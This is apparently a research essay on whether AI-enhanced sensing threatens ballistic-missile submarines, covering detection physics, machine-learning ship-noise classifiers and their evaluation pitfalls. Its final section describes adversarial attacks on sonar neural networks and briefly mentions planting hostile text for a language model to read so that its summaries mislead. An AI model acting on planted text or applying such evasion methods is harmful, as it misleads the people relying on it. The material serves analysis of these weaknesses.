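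### Who gains more from better sensors

A navy protecting an SSBN can use the same sensors and software as a navy hunting one. Stefanick argues that the protector will usually benefit more, and expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years.

In a bastion, an intruding attack submarine searches for the SSBN while the defenders' seabed sensors and drones listen for the intruder. If both searches are random, the chance that the defenders succeed first is their detection rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If their rate is three times the intruder's, they will find the intruder first 75% of the time, and they can raise their rate by laying more sensors.

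Even an intruder that finds the SSBN first risks detection, because the SSBN can lead any follower past sensors whose positions its own navy knows. Cold War analysts called this practice delousing. Geography also favours the defenders, since the hunter would have to bring everything from far away. The defenders can connect sensors to shore by cable and repair them, and their air defences can keep the hunter's patrol aircraft away.

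One weakness in this argument is that the two sides may not be equally quiet. If a Chinese SSBN radiates 115 decibels and an American attack submarine 95, under spherical spreading an American sonar can detect the SSBN from ten times as far away as an equally good Chinese sonar can detect the American submarine. But about ten such Chinese sensors on the seabed would make the two searches equally fast, and about thirty would give the defenders their 75%. An open-ocean network needs thousands, so the argument for bastions seems strong, provided the defenders can manage their own false alarms.

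The argument applies less to American SSBNs, which have no field of friendly sensors around them in the mid-Pacific. Stefanick's study doesn't cover the British and French boats.

A more recent study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar processing can improve detection, and that the improvement is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". A threat to SSBNs is therefore highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

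The sonar equation makes that result plausible, since AI on existing hydrophones can improve only some of its terms. But according to a summary of the article, the conclusion applies to SSBN forces that are survivable today, so it offers little reassurance to a navy whose submarines are already easy to follow.

*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, treats communication as the main obstacle to AI "kill webs", networks of devices that share data to find and attack a target. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor argue that the physics of water sharply limits these networks, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told O'Connor that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a distant underwater drone.

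This matters especially for AI, which could help partly by combining faint signals from many sensors. If each sensor processes its own recordings and reports only likely detections, its reports can be very short, but sounds too faint to be convincing alone are lost. Pooling the raw recordings first can reveal a quieter target, but requires sending far more data. A seabed cable can carry that much data, but a drone that has to send sound pulses through the water, or surface to use radio, generally can't do so continuously and stay hidden. The Brookings argument therefore applies much more strongly to roaming drones than to cabled sensors near a coast.

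### The case for a transparent ocean

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University, takes the opposite view. It concludes that the oceans will probably become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that navies could reliably find submarines in them. Its subtitle says that countering the new sensors "may be insuperable".

In the study, which came out of a workshop, contributors from marine science, nuclear physics, engineering and national security reasoned from first principles about how new technologies could detect SSBNs. A participant's account, the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), names ocean sensing, data analytics and AI as technologies that might permanently change the balance between submarines and the forces searching for them.

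Such a broad approach can catch possibilities that a review of existing devices would miss, which matters because a hunter needs only one kind of sensor that works. But a workshop's judgement that sensing will improve does not provide the detection range, false alarm rate or interval between looks that a search calculation needs.

Later authors have disagreed. *Climate Change and Military Power* objects that predictions of transparency assume an unchanging ocean, and adds that people who have operated or hunted submarines don't take the idea seriously. They know things outsiders don't, although many have also built careers on submarines. Sanchez disagrees with the Australian forecast most directly. Stefanick's 20 years end around 2045, so Stefanick and the Australians could both be right.

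In a 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, David Stupples argues that networked drones, satellite radar and new magnetic sensors will make even the quietest submarine harder to hide.

#### Drones

Drones are slow, but a large number of them could still search a wide area quickly. A thousand drones moving at 3 knots, each able to hear an SSBN at 10 kilometres, could sweep 10 million square kilometres in about four days and would have a 95% chance of finding a given boat within 11 days, which would be a serious threat. However, a small drone can't carry a long array of hydrophones, and if its range against a quiet boat were only 1 kilometre, reaching the same 95% chance would take almost four months.

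The drones would also have to operate largely on their own, and Furgolle (2026), writing for the French institute IFRI, describes the move from automated to autonomous underwater vehicles as still in its infancy. O'Connor reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the large American drone Orca has run about five years late. A delay in one programme is little evidence of what navies will have by 2050, but it suggests that a fleet of thousands isn't close.

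#### Magnetic sensors

A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. *Climate Change and Military Power* puts the range of existing magnetic detectors at up to 1,500 metres. An aircraft carrying one at 400 kilometres an hour could still sweep up to 1,200 square kilometres an hour, more than three times as much as the submarine hunter with a 10-kilometre sonar. In practice it would sweep less, because the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth take up part of the detector's range.

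Quantum magnetometers might extend the range of magnetic detection, but a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so ten times the range requires a thousand times the sensitivity. If an aircraft could use the full sensitivity of such a sensor, it could sweep 10 million square kilometres in about five weeks, and 35 aircraft could do it in a day. Secrecy about open-ocean patrols would then give submarines very little protection.

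Natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field make it hard to detect submarines magnetically at long range. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more of these changes, along with the magnetic effects of waves and of the aircraft carrying it. AI might help subtract this background, especially with several sensors flying together. Stefanick holds that a submarine's magnetic and electric fields are so small that sensors can detect them only nearby. Supporters of magnetic detection would need to show a low false alarm rate at long range over a real sea.

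#### Satellites

Radar cannot directly detect an SSBN at patrol depth, but a submarine leaves a turbulent wake and disturbs the layers of warm and cold water around it. Stupples argues that satellite radar can pick up the resulting ripples and temperature differences at the sea surface. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect surface changes in certain conditions, but finds no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow SSBNs.

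An SSBN about 170 metres long can't avoid disturbing the water, but it can make the surface effects much weaker by going slower and deeper. Wind, currents and ships also produce surface patterns, which can cause false alarms. After a detection, a satellite has to pass over again before the area where the submarine could be grows too large. More satellites would shorten the wait, and better image software might reduce false alarms, but neither can detect a disturbance that never reached the surface.

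The sea may also become transparent in some places and not others. The Guardian raised this possibility in 2025 but described many of the announced breakthroughs, most of them from China, as speculative. The possibility fits the calculations well, because a strait or a shallow sea near a hostile coast needs relatively few sensors, and cables can connect them. Clark and Walton, in a Hudson Institute report on American submarines fighting in enemy bastions, conclude that crews will have to learn to use noise against sensors instead of relying on silence. An SSBN in the open Pacific can keep away from such places, though it may be exposed when it leaves port.

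### Simulated hunts from China

*AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, by Chen in the South China Morning Post, described research that Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute led in 2025. The system combines data from helicopter sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and salinity of the water. Chen reported that a submarine would have only a 5% chance of escaping. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) noted that the 95% success rate came from computer simulations and suggested that the study might be best seen in the context of psychological warfare.

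A simulated success rate depends on how loud the programmers make the submarine and how large an area the helicopter has to search. Helicopters have short ranges, so in a real war the crew would need another source for the submarine's rough location. If a wider search had a 10% chance of sending the helicopter to the right place, a 95% success rate there would mean an overall success rate of 9.5%.

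An earlier Chinese example of such research is *Intelligent decision technology in combat deduction based on soft actor-critic algorithm* (Wang, Wang and Luo, 2021). To improve on war simulations that follow fixed rules, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error, to train the pilot of a simulated anti-submarine helicopter. The paper's figures show the helicopter's tracks as it destroys a conventional and a nuclear-powered submarine, and compare its chance of winning under two decision algorithms. This tests which program uses better tactics in a simulated hunt, not whether sonar would detect the submarine.

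Another Chinese simulation, *Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* (2025), shows the gap more clearly. The user enters information about the battlefield, including both sides' locations and acoustic properties, and the simulated drone then attacks. This is a sensible way to study underwater weapons, but it leaves out the search for the submarine.

Chinese researchers are also training software to help submarines escape. In *A Semi-supervised Learning Method for Intelligent Decision Making of Submarine Maneuvering Evasion* (2024), Yang, Wu and colleagues at the navy's submarine academy in Qingdao trained a program to choose evasive manoeuvres from sparse information, using three years of records from commanders' tactical exercises. They built one dataset with a complete view of the engagement and another limited to what one side could see, which is closer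 to what a captain faces. A hunting program that beats a submarine with scripted moves might do much worse against one using software like this.

### A century of research in ten years

All of these estimates assume that research continues at roughly its usual pace. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. After ten years at that rate, the science in 2040 would be where it would otherwise have been in about 2130. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class SSBNs first deployed, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected for the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates.

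Even if the scenario is right about the speed of research, it could be wrong about submarines. Faster work on algorithms would bring processing gain close to its statistical limit sooner, but another century of work could not push it past that limit. Once processing gain is near the limit, a navy with the same hydrophones in the same places could gain little more from better software.

Hardware has more room to improve. Under spherical spreading, 20 extra decibels would extend a 10-kilometre detection range to 100 kilometres and cut the sensors needed to cover 10 million square kilometres from 32,000 to about 320. An ideal array gains 20 decibels from a hundred times as many hydrophones. Building an array that large is physically possible, although fluctuations in the ocean reduce the benefit. Still, AI that made hydrophones, cables and drones very cheap might threaten submarines more than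 AI that analysed the hydrophones' recordings.

Faster research would also give submarines better decoys and better warning of approaching hunters. But *Climate Change and Military Power* reports a general view that navies have already used most of the big opportunities for making submarines quieter, so a century of extra research might help hunters more than submarine builders. Even a brilliant sensor design would still have to go through sea trials, and ships would have to lay the sensors one stretch of seabed at a time. OpenAI's scenario is a good reason to watch for cheap mass-produced sensors or a proven long-range magnetic detector, but it doesn't establish that the oceans will be transparent by 2040.

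### A warmer ocean

Climate change is altering the ocean in ways that can change sonar ranges as much as a substantial improvement in software. *Climate Change and Military Power* uses simulations to compare average conditions in 1970–1999 with those projected for 2070–2099 under very high greenhouse gas emissions, the worst case that climate modellers commonly use. The simulated passive sonar can tolerate 80 decibels of loss, which would give it a range of 10 kilometres under spherical spreading.

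| Area | Submarine depth | Range in 1970–1999 | Range in 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic, near the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | up to almost 100 km |
| North Atlantic, near the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| North Atlantic, near the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Sea of Japan, with the sonar also near 100 m | 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

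Warming slightly shortens detection ranges in the Philippine Sea, for example from 10 to 7 kilometres, and does not significantly change them in the South China Sea. It would therefore do little to hide Chinese SSBNs in their southern bastion, but it could do a lot to hide boats deep in the North Atlantic. Cutting a sensor's range from 60 to 20 kilometres reduces the area it covers to a ninth, so a navy would need nine times as many sensors to watch the same water.

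These are averages over thirty years, and sound conditions on a given day could be very different. The simulations also hold background noise, submarine noise and sonar quality constant, though all three will probably change by the end of the century. Growing ship traffic would probably make the sea louder and submarines even harder to detect.

The results near the Bay of Biscay also matter for control, because in that future ocean a submarine would be harder to find while it stayed deep but easier to find if it came near the surface to receive orders instead of sending up a floating antenna.

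## Tests of machine learning on ship noise

Outsiders can't test how well software separates submarines from other sounds, because navies keep their submarine recordings secret. They can test similar software on recordings of merchant ships. In 2026 several groups did so more strictly than most earlier researchers had, and got far lower scores.

### From a recording to a label

The software company Kitware ran the largest of these tests on vessel types, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 vessels, recorded between 2016 and 2023 by two public hydrophones about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver.

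A hydrophone measures water pressure thousands of times a second. Kitware's program cuts the recording into five-second clips. Starting at the beginning of each clip, it takes a window of about a twentieth of a second and uses a Fourier transform to calculate how much of the sound lies at each frequency. It then moves the window forward by a quarter of its length and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the clip. The results are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, an image with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and brightness showing strength. A steady machinery hum appears as a horizontal line.

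The best results came from spectrograms on the Mel scale, which gives low frequencies more room:

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz. In a picture that runs up to 10,000 hertz, the lowest 1,000 hertz take up about a third of the height instead of a tenth. This suits ship noise because the tones that distinguish surface vessels lie below about 2,000 hertz, according to *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026).

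The researchers then treated the task as image recognition. They took neural networks that already recognised photographs and trained them on labelled spectrograms, adjusting the networks' internal numbers to reduce errors. Given a new clip, a network scores each class and labels the clip with the highest-scoring one. The main test used five classes: cargo ship, tanker, tug, passenger ship and background noise.

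The correct labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, type and position by radio. If one ship was within 2 kilometres and no other was near, the clip was labelled with that ship's type. If no ship was within 8 kilometres, the clip was labelled as background. A submerged submarine doesn't broadcast, so a clip of one passing alone would be labelled as background.

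Kitware's spectrograms also lose information, because a window of a twentieth of a second cannot separate tones less than about 20 hertz apart. Tyagi shows a ship with tones at 17, 34, 42, 50 and 59 hertz on two separate passages, and several of these would merge in Kitware's spectrograms. A navy that analyses minutes of sound at a time might therefore beat Kitware's scores with the same recordings.

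### Data leakage

Kitware's best network labelled 66.5% of clips correctly when no vessel appeared in both the training and the test recordings. Guessing would have scored 20%. When the researchers instead divided the clips at random, the same network scored 82.6%.

The difference comes from data leakage, which occurs when the test contains information that the model could have memorised in training. If a tug passes the hydrophone for ten minutes and the recording is cut into five-second clips, a random split puts some of those clips in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then learn the sound of that particular tug on that day and score well without learning what tugs have in common. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would recognise a different tug.

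Hashemi and colleagues repeated the comparison on two older datasets, with these results for their Swin network on Mel spectrograms:

| Dataset | Vessels | Classes | Accuracy when vessels may overlap | Accuracy with no shared vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 4 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 93 | 5 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip, balanced subset | 3,175 | 5 | 82.6% | 66.5% |

Leakage is probably not the only reason the stricter VTUAD score is so low. That version of the dataset has only five tankers, so after the division a network has to learn what a tanker sounds like from about four of them. In UniqueShip, doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio raised it by about one.

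If the trend continued, reaching 90% would require doubling the number of vessels more than nine times, to about two million, far more than the world's merchant fleet. Most of the improvement would have to come from a better method.

A bigger network may not classify ships better. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) tried to build a classifier small enough to run on a low-power underwater glider. Their small network reached 99% accuracy on ShipsEar, a widely used Spanish dataset, but they distrusted this result because the dataset comes as short clips and nobody can tell which clips belong to the same recording. On DeepShip, where they could keep whole recordings apart, a network with 157,000 parameters scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network with 71 times as many parameters did slightly worse in the validation runs.

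Soti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95%. Their version classified 99% of its training clips correctly but only 62% of the clips it had not trained on. They couldn't determine the cause because the original paper left out some of its methods. Even their own score of 0.72 may be slightly too high, because DeepShip has 609 recordings of 265 vessels and the same vessel could still appear in both the training and test data.

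### Recognising one particular vessel

A navy following an SSBN needs to identify the individual boat as well as its category. If the navy loses contact and picks up a submarine six hours later, it has to know whether this is the same boat.

In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this on merchant and other surface vessels. They built a corpus of 4,521 hours from the same Canadian observatory network and chose 50 vessels, each recorded on voyages at least six hours apart. Their model identified the right vessel 53% of the time and included it in its top five guesses almost 70% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 2% and 10%. Ships evidently have recognisable sounds, but the model had trained on all 50 vessels and had to choose one of them, with no option to label a ship as unknown.

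Tyagi set a harder task, in which the model had to match a recording of a ship to an earlier passage of the same ship in a library of 98 other recordings. It had not trained on any of the ships involved. The model ranked the right ship first in 25% of 96 searches and among the first ten in 53%. A conventional program that matches machinery tones ranked it first in 26%.

The model's figure was 41% before Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage. Some of these had looked like separate encounters in the catalogue, so the model had been matching the day's background noise as well as the ship.

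Tyagi then tested the model on a different network of hydrophones, where it did badly, and trained it further on 90 vessels from that network. Across all 38 searches, the right ship's typical place in the list improved from about 24th to about 7th, but the whole gain came from vessels included in the extra training. For seven vessels that Tyagi had held back, the model stayed at chance level and never put the right ship first in 17 searches. With only seven vessels, the test could have missed a modest improvement. Still, Tyagi has applied for a patent on parts of the method and so had an incentive to report a better result. Tyagi recommends the system only for giving analysts a shortlist.

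### Other waters and longer distances

UniqueShip's stricter test uses different vessels for training and testing, but all the recordings come from the same two hydrophones. The 66.5% result may therefore still overstate how well a classifier would perform if a navy moved it to another sea. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) reports that accuracy still falls by more than ten percentage points when the distance to the ship or the depth of the seabed changes.

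*Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how recording conditions change the spectrogram of one Spanish passenger ship, the *Minho Uno*. Wind adds vertical stripes, and greater distance and deeper water weaken the high frequencies. The researchers therefore gave their network a second task, such as estimating the distance, and trained the part that processes the ship's sound to discard information that helped with that task. Average accuracy on twelve ShipsEar classes reached 81%. But 65 of the 90 ShipsEar recordings were made within 50 metres of the ship and only one from beyond 200, so the result is little evidence of whether the method works at sonar ranges.

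Among UniqueShip's recordings, distance made almost no difference to whether the network was right, but every ship was within 2 kilometres, where a merchant ship is loud. Under spherical spreading, its sound would be 20 decibels weaker at 20 kilometres than at 2. The researchers also left out recordings with two or more ships nearby, though a sonar operator in a busy strait hears many ships at once.

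### When the target is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure for a submarine hunt. Suppose a surveillance system picks up 100,000 contacts and 10 of them are submarines. A program that labelled every contact "not a submarine" would be 99.99% accurate but would miss all 10.

Now suppose a detector catches 90% of submarines and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of everything else. It finds 9 of the 10 submarines. It also raises an alarm on 0.1% of the other 99,990 contacts, or about 100 of them. The share of alerts that are real is then:

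9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

About eleven in twelve alerts are false, although the detector seems excellent when judged by its two error rates. This base-rate problem arises whenever the target is rare. Catching all ten submarines would raise the share of real alerts only to 9%. To make half the alerts real, the navy would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of eleven, to about 0.009%.

For *QiandaoEar22*, Du and Hong (2024) recorded boats on a Chinese lake, mostly from within about a kilometre, and trained neural networks to tell boat noise from background. Their best network was right 99.8% of the time and raised false alarms on 0.43% of background clips. Each clip lasts three seconds, so one hydrophone listening to an empty lake would raise about five false alarms an hour, and a thousand hydrophones would raise about 5,000. A real system would wait for several suspicious clips in a row,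 but this reduces false alarms only if the errors are scattered at random.

A network's errors may not be independent from one clip to the next. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict, without using the audio, whether their network had labelled a clip correctly. Always predicting a correct label would be right 62% of the time. Given the vessel's identity, the program was right about 77% of the time, so the errors cluster on particular ships. The network may therefore keep mistaking a trawler for a submarine if their gearboxes sound alike, even after another hour of listening.

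A second, different method can help more. The scores from Tyagi's learned model and the conventional tone-matcher were only moderately correlated, and averaging them ranked the right ship first in 35% of searches instead of about 25%. Hunters can also check an alarm without sonar. If a ship is broadcasting its position exactly where the alarm came from, the contact is probably that ship. This check could remove many of the 100 false alarms, but not those caused by whales or by fishing boats with their transmitters off.

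These datasets are too small to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. If a detector raises no alarms on n unfamiliar vessels, its actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. One test set from UniqueShip's balanced subset contains roughly 320 vessels, so even a perfect score would only show a rate below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 unfamiliar vessels with no false alarms.

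### The recordings navies keep

The public datasets lack submarines partly because navies remove them. Ocean Networks Canada runs the observatory behind UniqueShip and ONCship. Juniper (2017), a scientist there, explained that during nearby naval exercises, military computers divert the live sound for review and redaction before release. Braga (2014), in *The Navy Is Tracking Some Strange Sounds Coming from the Ocean*, described one of these computers, kept in a padlocked cage on Vancouver Island. The diversions happened a few times a month and lasted from hours to days. Some were meant only to stop outsiders from working out when the navy was exercising. The US Navy said it kept less than 5% of what it diverted.

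ONCship includes about eleven hours of recordings labelled "military", but those labels come from vessels that were broadcasting their identity, which a submarine on patrol would not do. The closest thing to a submarine in any of these tests is a small underwater drone that Du and Hong recorded in a lake. Their networks recognised it well, but Du and Hong trained and tested them on clips of the same drone.

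Navies have much better data. SeaWaves' *The French Navy rewards excellence in acoustic intelligence* reports that the French Navy's acoustic centre in Toulon has recordings of Soviet submarines going back to 1988, and that one of its analysts made 734 acoustic measurements on submarines during her career. The centre has been working with the French company Preligens on AI to analyse such sounds. Defense News' *France turns to AI for signals analysis in underwater acoustics war* (2024) reported plans to test the AI aboard submarines by the end of 2024 and put it into operation in 2025.

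Secret recordings would fill the most obvious gap, since a classifier can't learn a class that is missing from its training data. They could also supply repeat recordings of the same vessel, and Tyagi blames the shortage of these for the poor results on unfamiliar vessels. Of the 646 ships in Tyagi's training set, 500 had only one recording, so the model had few examples of how the same ship's noise changes from one encounter to another. A navy can send its own submarine past its hydrophones at several speeds, on different days, as often as it likes.

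A navy's recordings of enemy submarines come from occasions when somebody detected the boat, so they probably over-represent noisy boats, high speeds and short distances. The quietest patrols left no recordings. A classifier could therefore do very well on such an archive and still fail on the boats that matter most to a second strike. Nor can anybody have patrol recordings of a new submarine, such as China's Type 096, before it goes on patrol.

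Enemy SSBNs are also few. A navy with recordings of four boats in a class of six would have to keep at least one boat's recordings out of training to test its classifier properly, and one boat is a very small test. If it instead split the clips from all four boats at random between training and testing, it could repeat VTUAD's mistake, and no outside researcher could catch it because the work would be secret.

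Public research may still help navies. Kitware's *Advancing Undersea Soundscape Awareness* (2025) calls the shortage of labelled recordings a primary challenge. To work around it, the company trains general models on plentiful sounds, including speech, birds and bats, so that they need fewer underwater examples later. The Pentagon could then finish the training on recordings that Kitware never sees. The public evidence for the method is modest so far. When Cao and colleagues added almost 4,000 hours of underwater sound to a model's general audio training data, its accuracy on DeepShip rose from 61.8% to 62.5%.

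### The same classifier on both sides

Memorising individual vessels can help a hunter. A navy that has recorded all six of China's Type 094 boats wants software that remembers each of them, so its task is closer to the test with 50 known ships than to the test with unfamiliar ones. The 53% result on merchant ships might be much higher with long, clean recordings. The advantage would shrink if a refit changed a boat's machinery or the hunter used a new kind of sensor.

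The hunter's harder problem is telling submarines from everything else in the sea. Few of the thousands of merchant ships, trawlers and whales near a patrol area will have been in the training set, and each unfamiliar one could cause a false alarm. The public results support using a classifier to rank contacts so that scarce analysts and aircraft start with the most suspicious, but not sending a weapon or claiming to have located a whole SSBN force based on its output alone.

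Naval Group, the French shipbuilder, describes a similar aid for a submarine's own crew, an algorithm that ranks sounds by how dangerous they are. Soti and colleagues' results suggest that limited computing power needn't be an obstacle, since their small network performed as well as the large one.

A single boat also hears far fewer contacts than an ocean-wide network. If it met 100 new contacts a day for 80 days, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise about eight false alarms, few enough for the crew to investigate each one. But if one hostile attack submarine came near in that time, only about one alert in ten would be real, hardly better than the hunter's share.

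A hunter who mistakes a trawler for a submarine wastes a flight, but an SSBN captain who believes a false alarm may speed up, which makes noise, or go deep and lose radio contact. A miss could be worse, because an attack submarine that the software classed as harmless could follow the SSBN for days. Attack submarines are quiet and navies rarely publish recordings of them, so the public tests give almost no idea how often software would miss one. The tests also involve ships whose crews weren't trying to fool a classifier. The attention a sonar operator would still pay to the sounds ranked lowest depends as much on the operator as on the software.

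## Experiments in deceiving the machines

A submarine's crew has good reason to fool a classifier. A navy could attack an enemy's software by sending misleading sounds into the water, putting false data on a network, corrupting the training data or the program, or placing hostile text where a language model will read it. Which side gains depends on whose software is fooled.

| Manipulation | If it fools the hunters | If it fools an SSBN or its protectors |
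|---|---|---|
| Misleading sound | They miss the SSBN or chase a decoy | An attack submarine slips past, or a false alarm drives the boat deep and out of radio contact |
| False data on a network | They take the SSBN for a merchant ship | Staff ashore send the captain a wrong picture of nearby ships |
| Poisoned training data or tampered software | They overlook a whole class of submarine | Every boat with the same software has the same blind spot |
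| Hostile text | A summary plays down a real contact | Advice to the captain or to staff ashore repeats what the enemy wanted |

Researchers have tested misleading sounds on sonar software, but only in simulation or on recordings. False ship positions have appeared in real tracking data. Almost all the evidence on data poisoning and hostile text comes from systems unrelated to submarines.

### Hiding a submarine with a second sound

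*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) describes a simulation, run at the US Naval Postgraduate School, of a submarine trying to pass an underwater detector unnoticed. A second sound source near the submarine, called the interferer, plays a faint sound. The detector turns the combined sound into a spectrogram, which a neural network classifies as showing a submarine or not.

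Most earlier attacks on neural networks depended on the attacker being able to edit the input file. A submarine can't edit that file, so it can change what the hydrophone picks up only by making a sound that then has to travel through the water.

Training a network reduces its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Bassett and colleagues kept the network fixed and adjusted the interferer's sound to make the loss as large as possible. The sound had to obey the wave equation on its way to the detector, and it could contain only frequencies between 100 and 6,000 hertz, to represent a real loudspeaker. Starting from silence, their program changed the sound in small steps that raised the loss, and stopped once the network gave the wrong answer. Stopping then kept the sound faint, which saves energy and makes the sound harder to notice.

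Three networks, originally built to recognise photographs, correctly labelled 95.9% to 97.8% of 800 test recordings when there was no interfering sound. With the interference, two of them got every recording wrong and the third got one right. In a typical case, a network was 99% confident that a 260-hertz tone came from the submarine, but an interfering sound with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude (20 decibels quieter) cut that confidence to 0.01%.

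The interferer did not need to cancel the submarine's noise. In another example, the submarine emitted a 70-hertz tone, below the interferer's range, so the tone must still have been in the recording when the network labelled it harmless. The interferer also made the networks report a submarine in recordings of harmless tones, which made up half of the test recordings.

### How far the simulation is from the sea

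These results come from a very simple simulated sea. It was a flat square 100 metres across, with no surface or seabed and therefore no echoes, and nothing in it moved. The submarine was about 79 metres from the detector, with the interferer 8 metres in front of it, directly between the two. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real shallow water, echoes of a single sound can arrive spread over more than a tenth of a second. That could smear a carefully shaped signal, and each simulated recording lasted only one second.

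The submarine was also simple, emitting one pure tone of up to 400 hertz, and anything higher counted as harmless. A conventional program that measured the frequency of the loudest tone could probably have done the same job, and a sound ten times weaker would hardly have affected it. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on this kind of neural network than against relying on sonar software in general.

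As the attacker, Bassett and colleagues also had the network's internal parameters and the detector's exact position, and they fitted each interfering sound to a single recording, including its random background noise. An attacker at sea could not know that noise in advance. The team suggests looking for a "universal" sound that works against any background; other researchers have found equivalents for photographs. Until someone shows that such a sound still works after travelling through real water, a captain would be rash to depend on this technique.

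An attacker might learn a network's weights more easily if the device running it can be captured. Omeke and colleagues report that DARPA has scattered thousands of floats that classify vessels with onboard software, and a navy that leaves sensors drifting at sea has to expect rivals to recover some. It can guard software inside an aircraft or a submarine much better.

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), from China's National University of Defense Technology, directly altered spectrograms of real ship noise from the ShipsEar and DeepShip datasets, without passing any altered sound through water. Under the stronger alterations, the accuracy of four networks fell from over 90% to below 25% on ShipsEar and from about 78% to below 20% on DeepShip. These scores are roughly what guessing would achieve on ShipsEar's five classes and worse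 than guessing on DeepShip's four. Data leakage between clips of the same recording probably inflated the starting scores.

The study describes the alterations as imperceptible to human hearing, since they were 14 to 25 decibels weaker than the ship noise. But the researchers edited a picture of a sound and never played the result, and there may be no sound a loudspeaker could send through the sea that would produce the edited picture. Many of the errors would also have been useless to a submarine. For example, the attack often caused tankers to be classified as cargo ships, because it was designed to produce any wrong answer and those two classes were close together.

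### Who would use misleading sound

In the scenario that Bassett and colleagues chose, an intruder passes a fixed detector. Fooling the detector could endanger an SSBN or protect one, depending on which submarine is the intruder. An attack submarine that fools a detector guarding a bastion exposes the SSBN inside, whereas a noisy Chinese SSBN could use the same deception to slip through a strait that a rival watches and reach the open Pacific.

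Playing misleading sound mainly helps submarines that sensors can already detect. A very quiet submarine in mid-ocean has little use for it. That submarine is safe because no sensor can detect it, so no classifier has its sound to analyze, and any extra sound could reveal it.

Decoys may be more practical than a sound tailored to the network, because they require much less knowledge of it. Omeke and colleagues list false targets that overwhelm a detection system, and artificial whale calls that mask a submarine, among the attacks a capable enemy could attempt, but they cite no real use of either. Still, a hunter who already has many false alarms to check would struggle to handle more, and has to investigate a good imitation before ruling it out. This favours the SSBN, because the defender only has to waste time that the hunter needs to find the real boat.

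Decoys are less useful against the decision aid aboard an SSBN. An enemy who wanted to frighten a captain into diving deep would have to play a decoy sound within range of the boat's sonar, and an enemy who knows where to play it has already done much of the search. The exception is a narrow exit from port, where the enemy knows the route in advance.

### Attacks on sonar images

Other experiments involve side-scan sonar, which sends sound out sideways from a vehicle to build up a picture of the seabed and objects on it. Navies use these pictures to look for mines, and a mine that software missed could sink an SSBN leaving port. This type of sonar is not suited to finding an SSBN on patrol.

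Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, tested a small network that finds harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater drone in the Portuguese port of Leixões. One attack slightly changed the brightness of every pixel, and another darkened a few horizontal lines to imitate the black stripes that appeared when a storm lifted the sonar out of the water. The network was fragile against both. In the median case, the first attack worked once it could change each pixel's brightness by 0.7%, and the second once it could darken the chosen lines by about 4.6%.

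The researchers then retrained the network on images that had fooled it, which raised the median limits to about 1.4% and 6.4%. The second increase, 1.85 percentage points, was the best improvement in robustness they reported. An attacker would have to make slightly larger changes, but they would still be small.

Retraining also changed how the network behaved on ordinary images. These are the results for the version that trained on the altered-brightness images for 15 rounds:

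| Test images | Walls found, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Average precision, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% → 54% | 76 → 15 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Taken at the surface in wind | 59% → 37% | 28 → 0 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Taken in a storm | 74% → 53% | 143 → 32 | 0.69 → 0.71 |

Aubard and colleagues regard the retrained network as more reliable because it raises far fewer false alarms. But it also misses many more walls, as any detector does when made less sensitive. Average precision, which scores a detector across all its settings, improved only modestly. A crew hunting submarines might welcome the change if false alarms were swamping them, but a minehunter clearing the way for an SSBN probably wouldn't, because a missed mine could sink the submarine.

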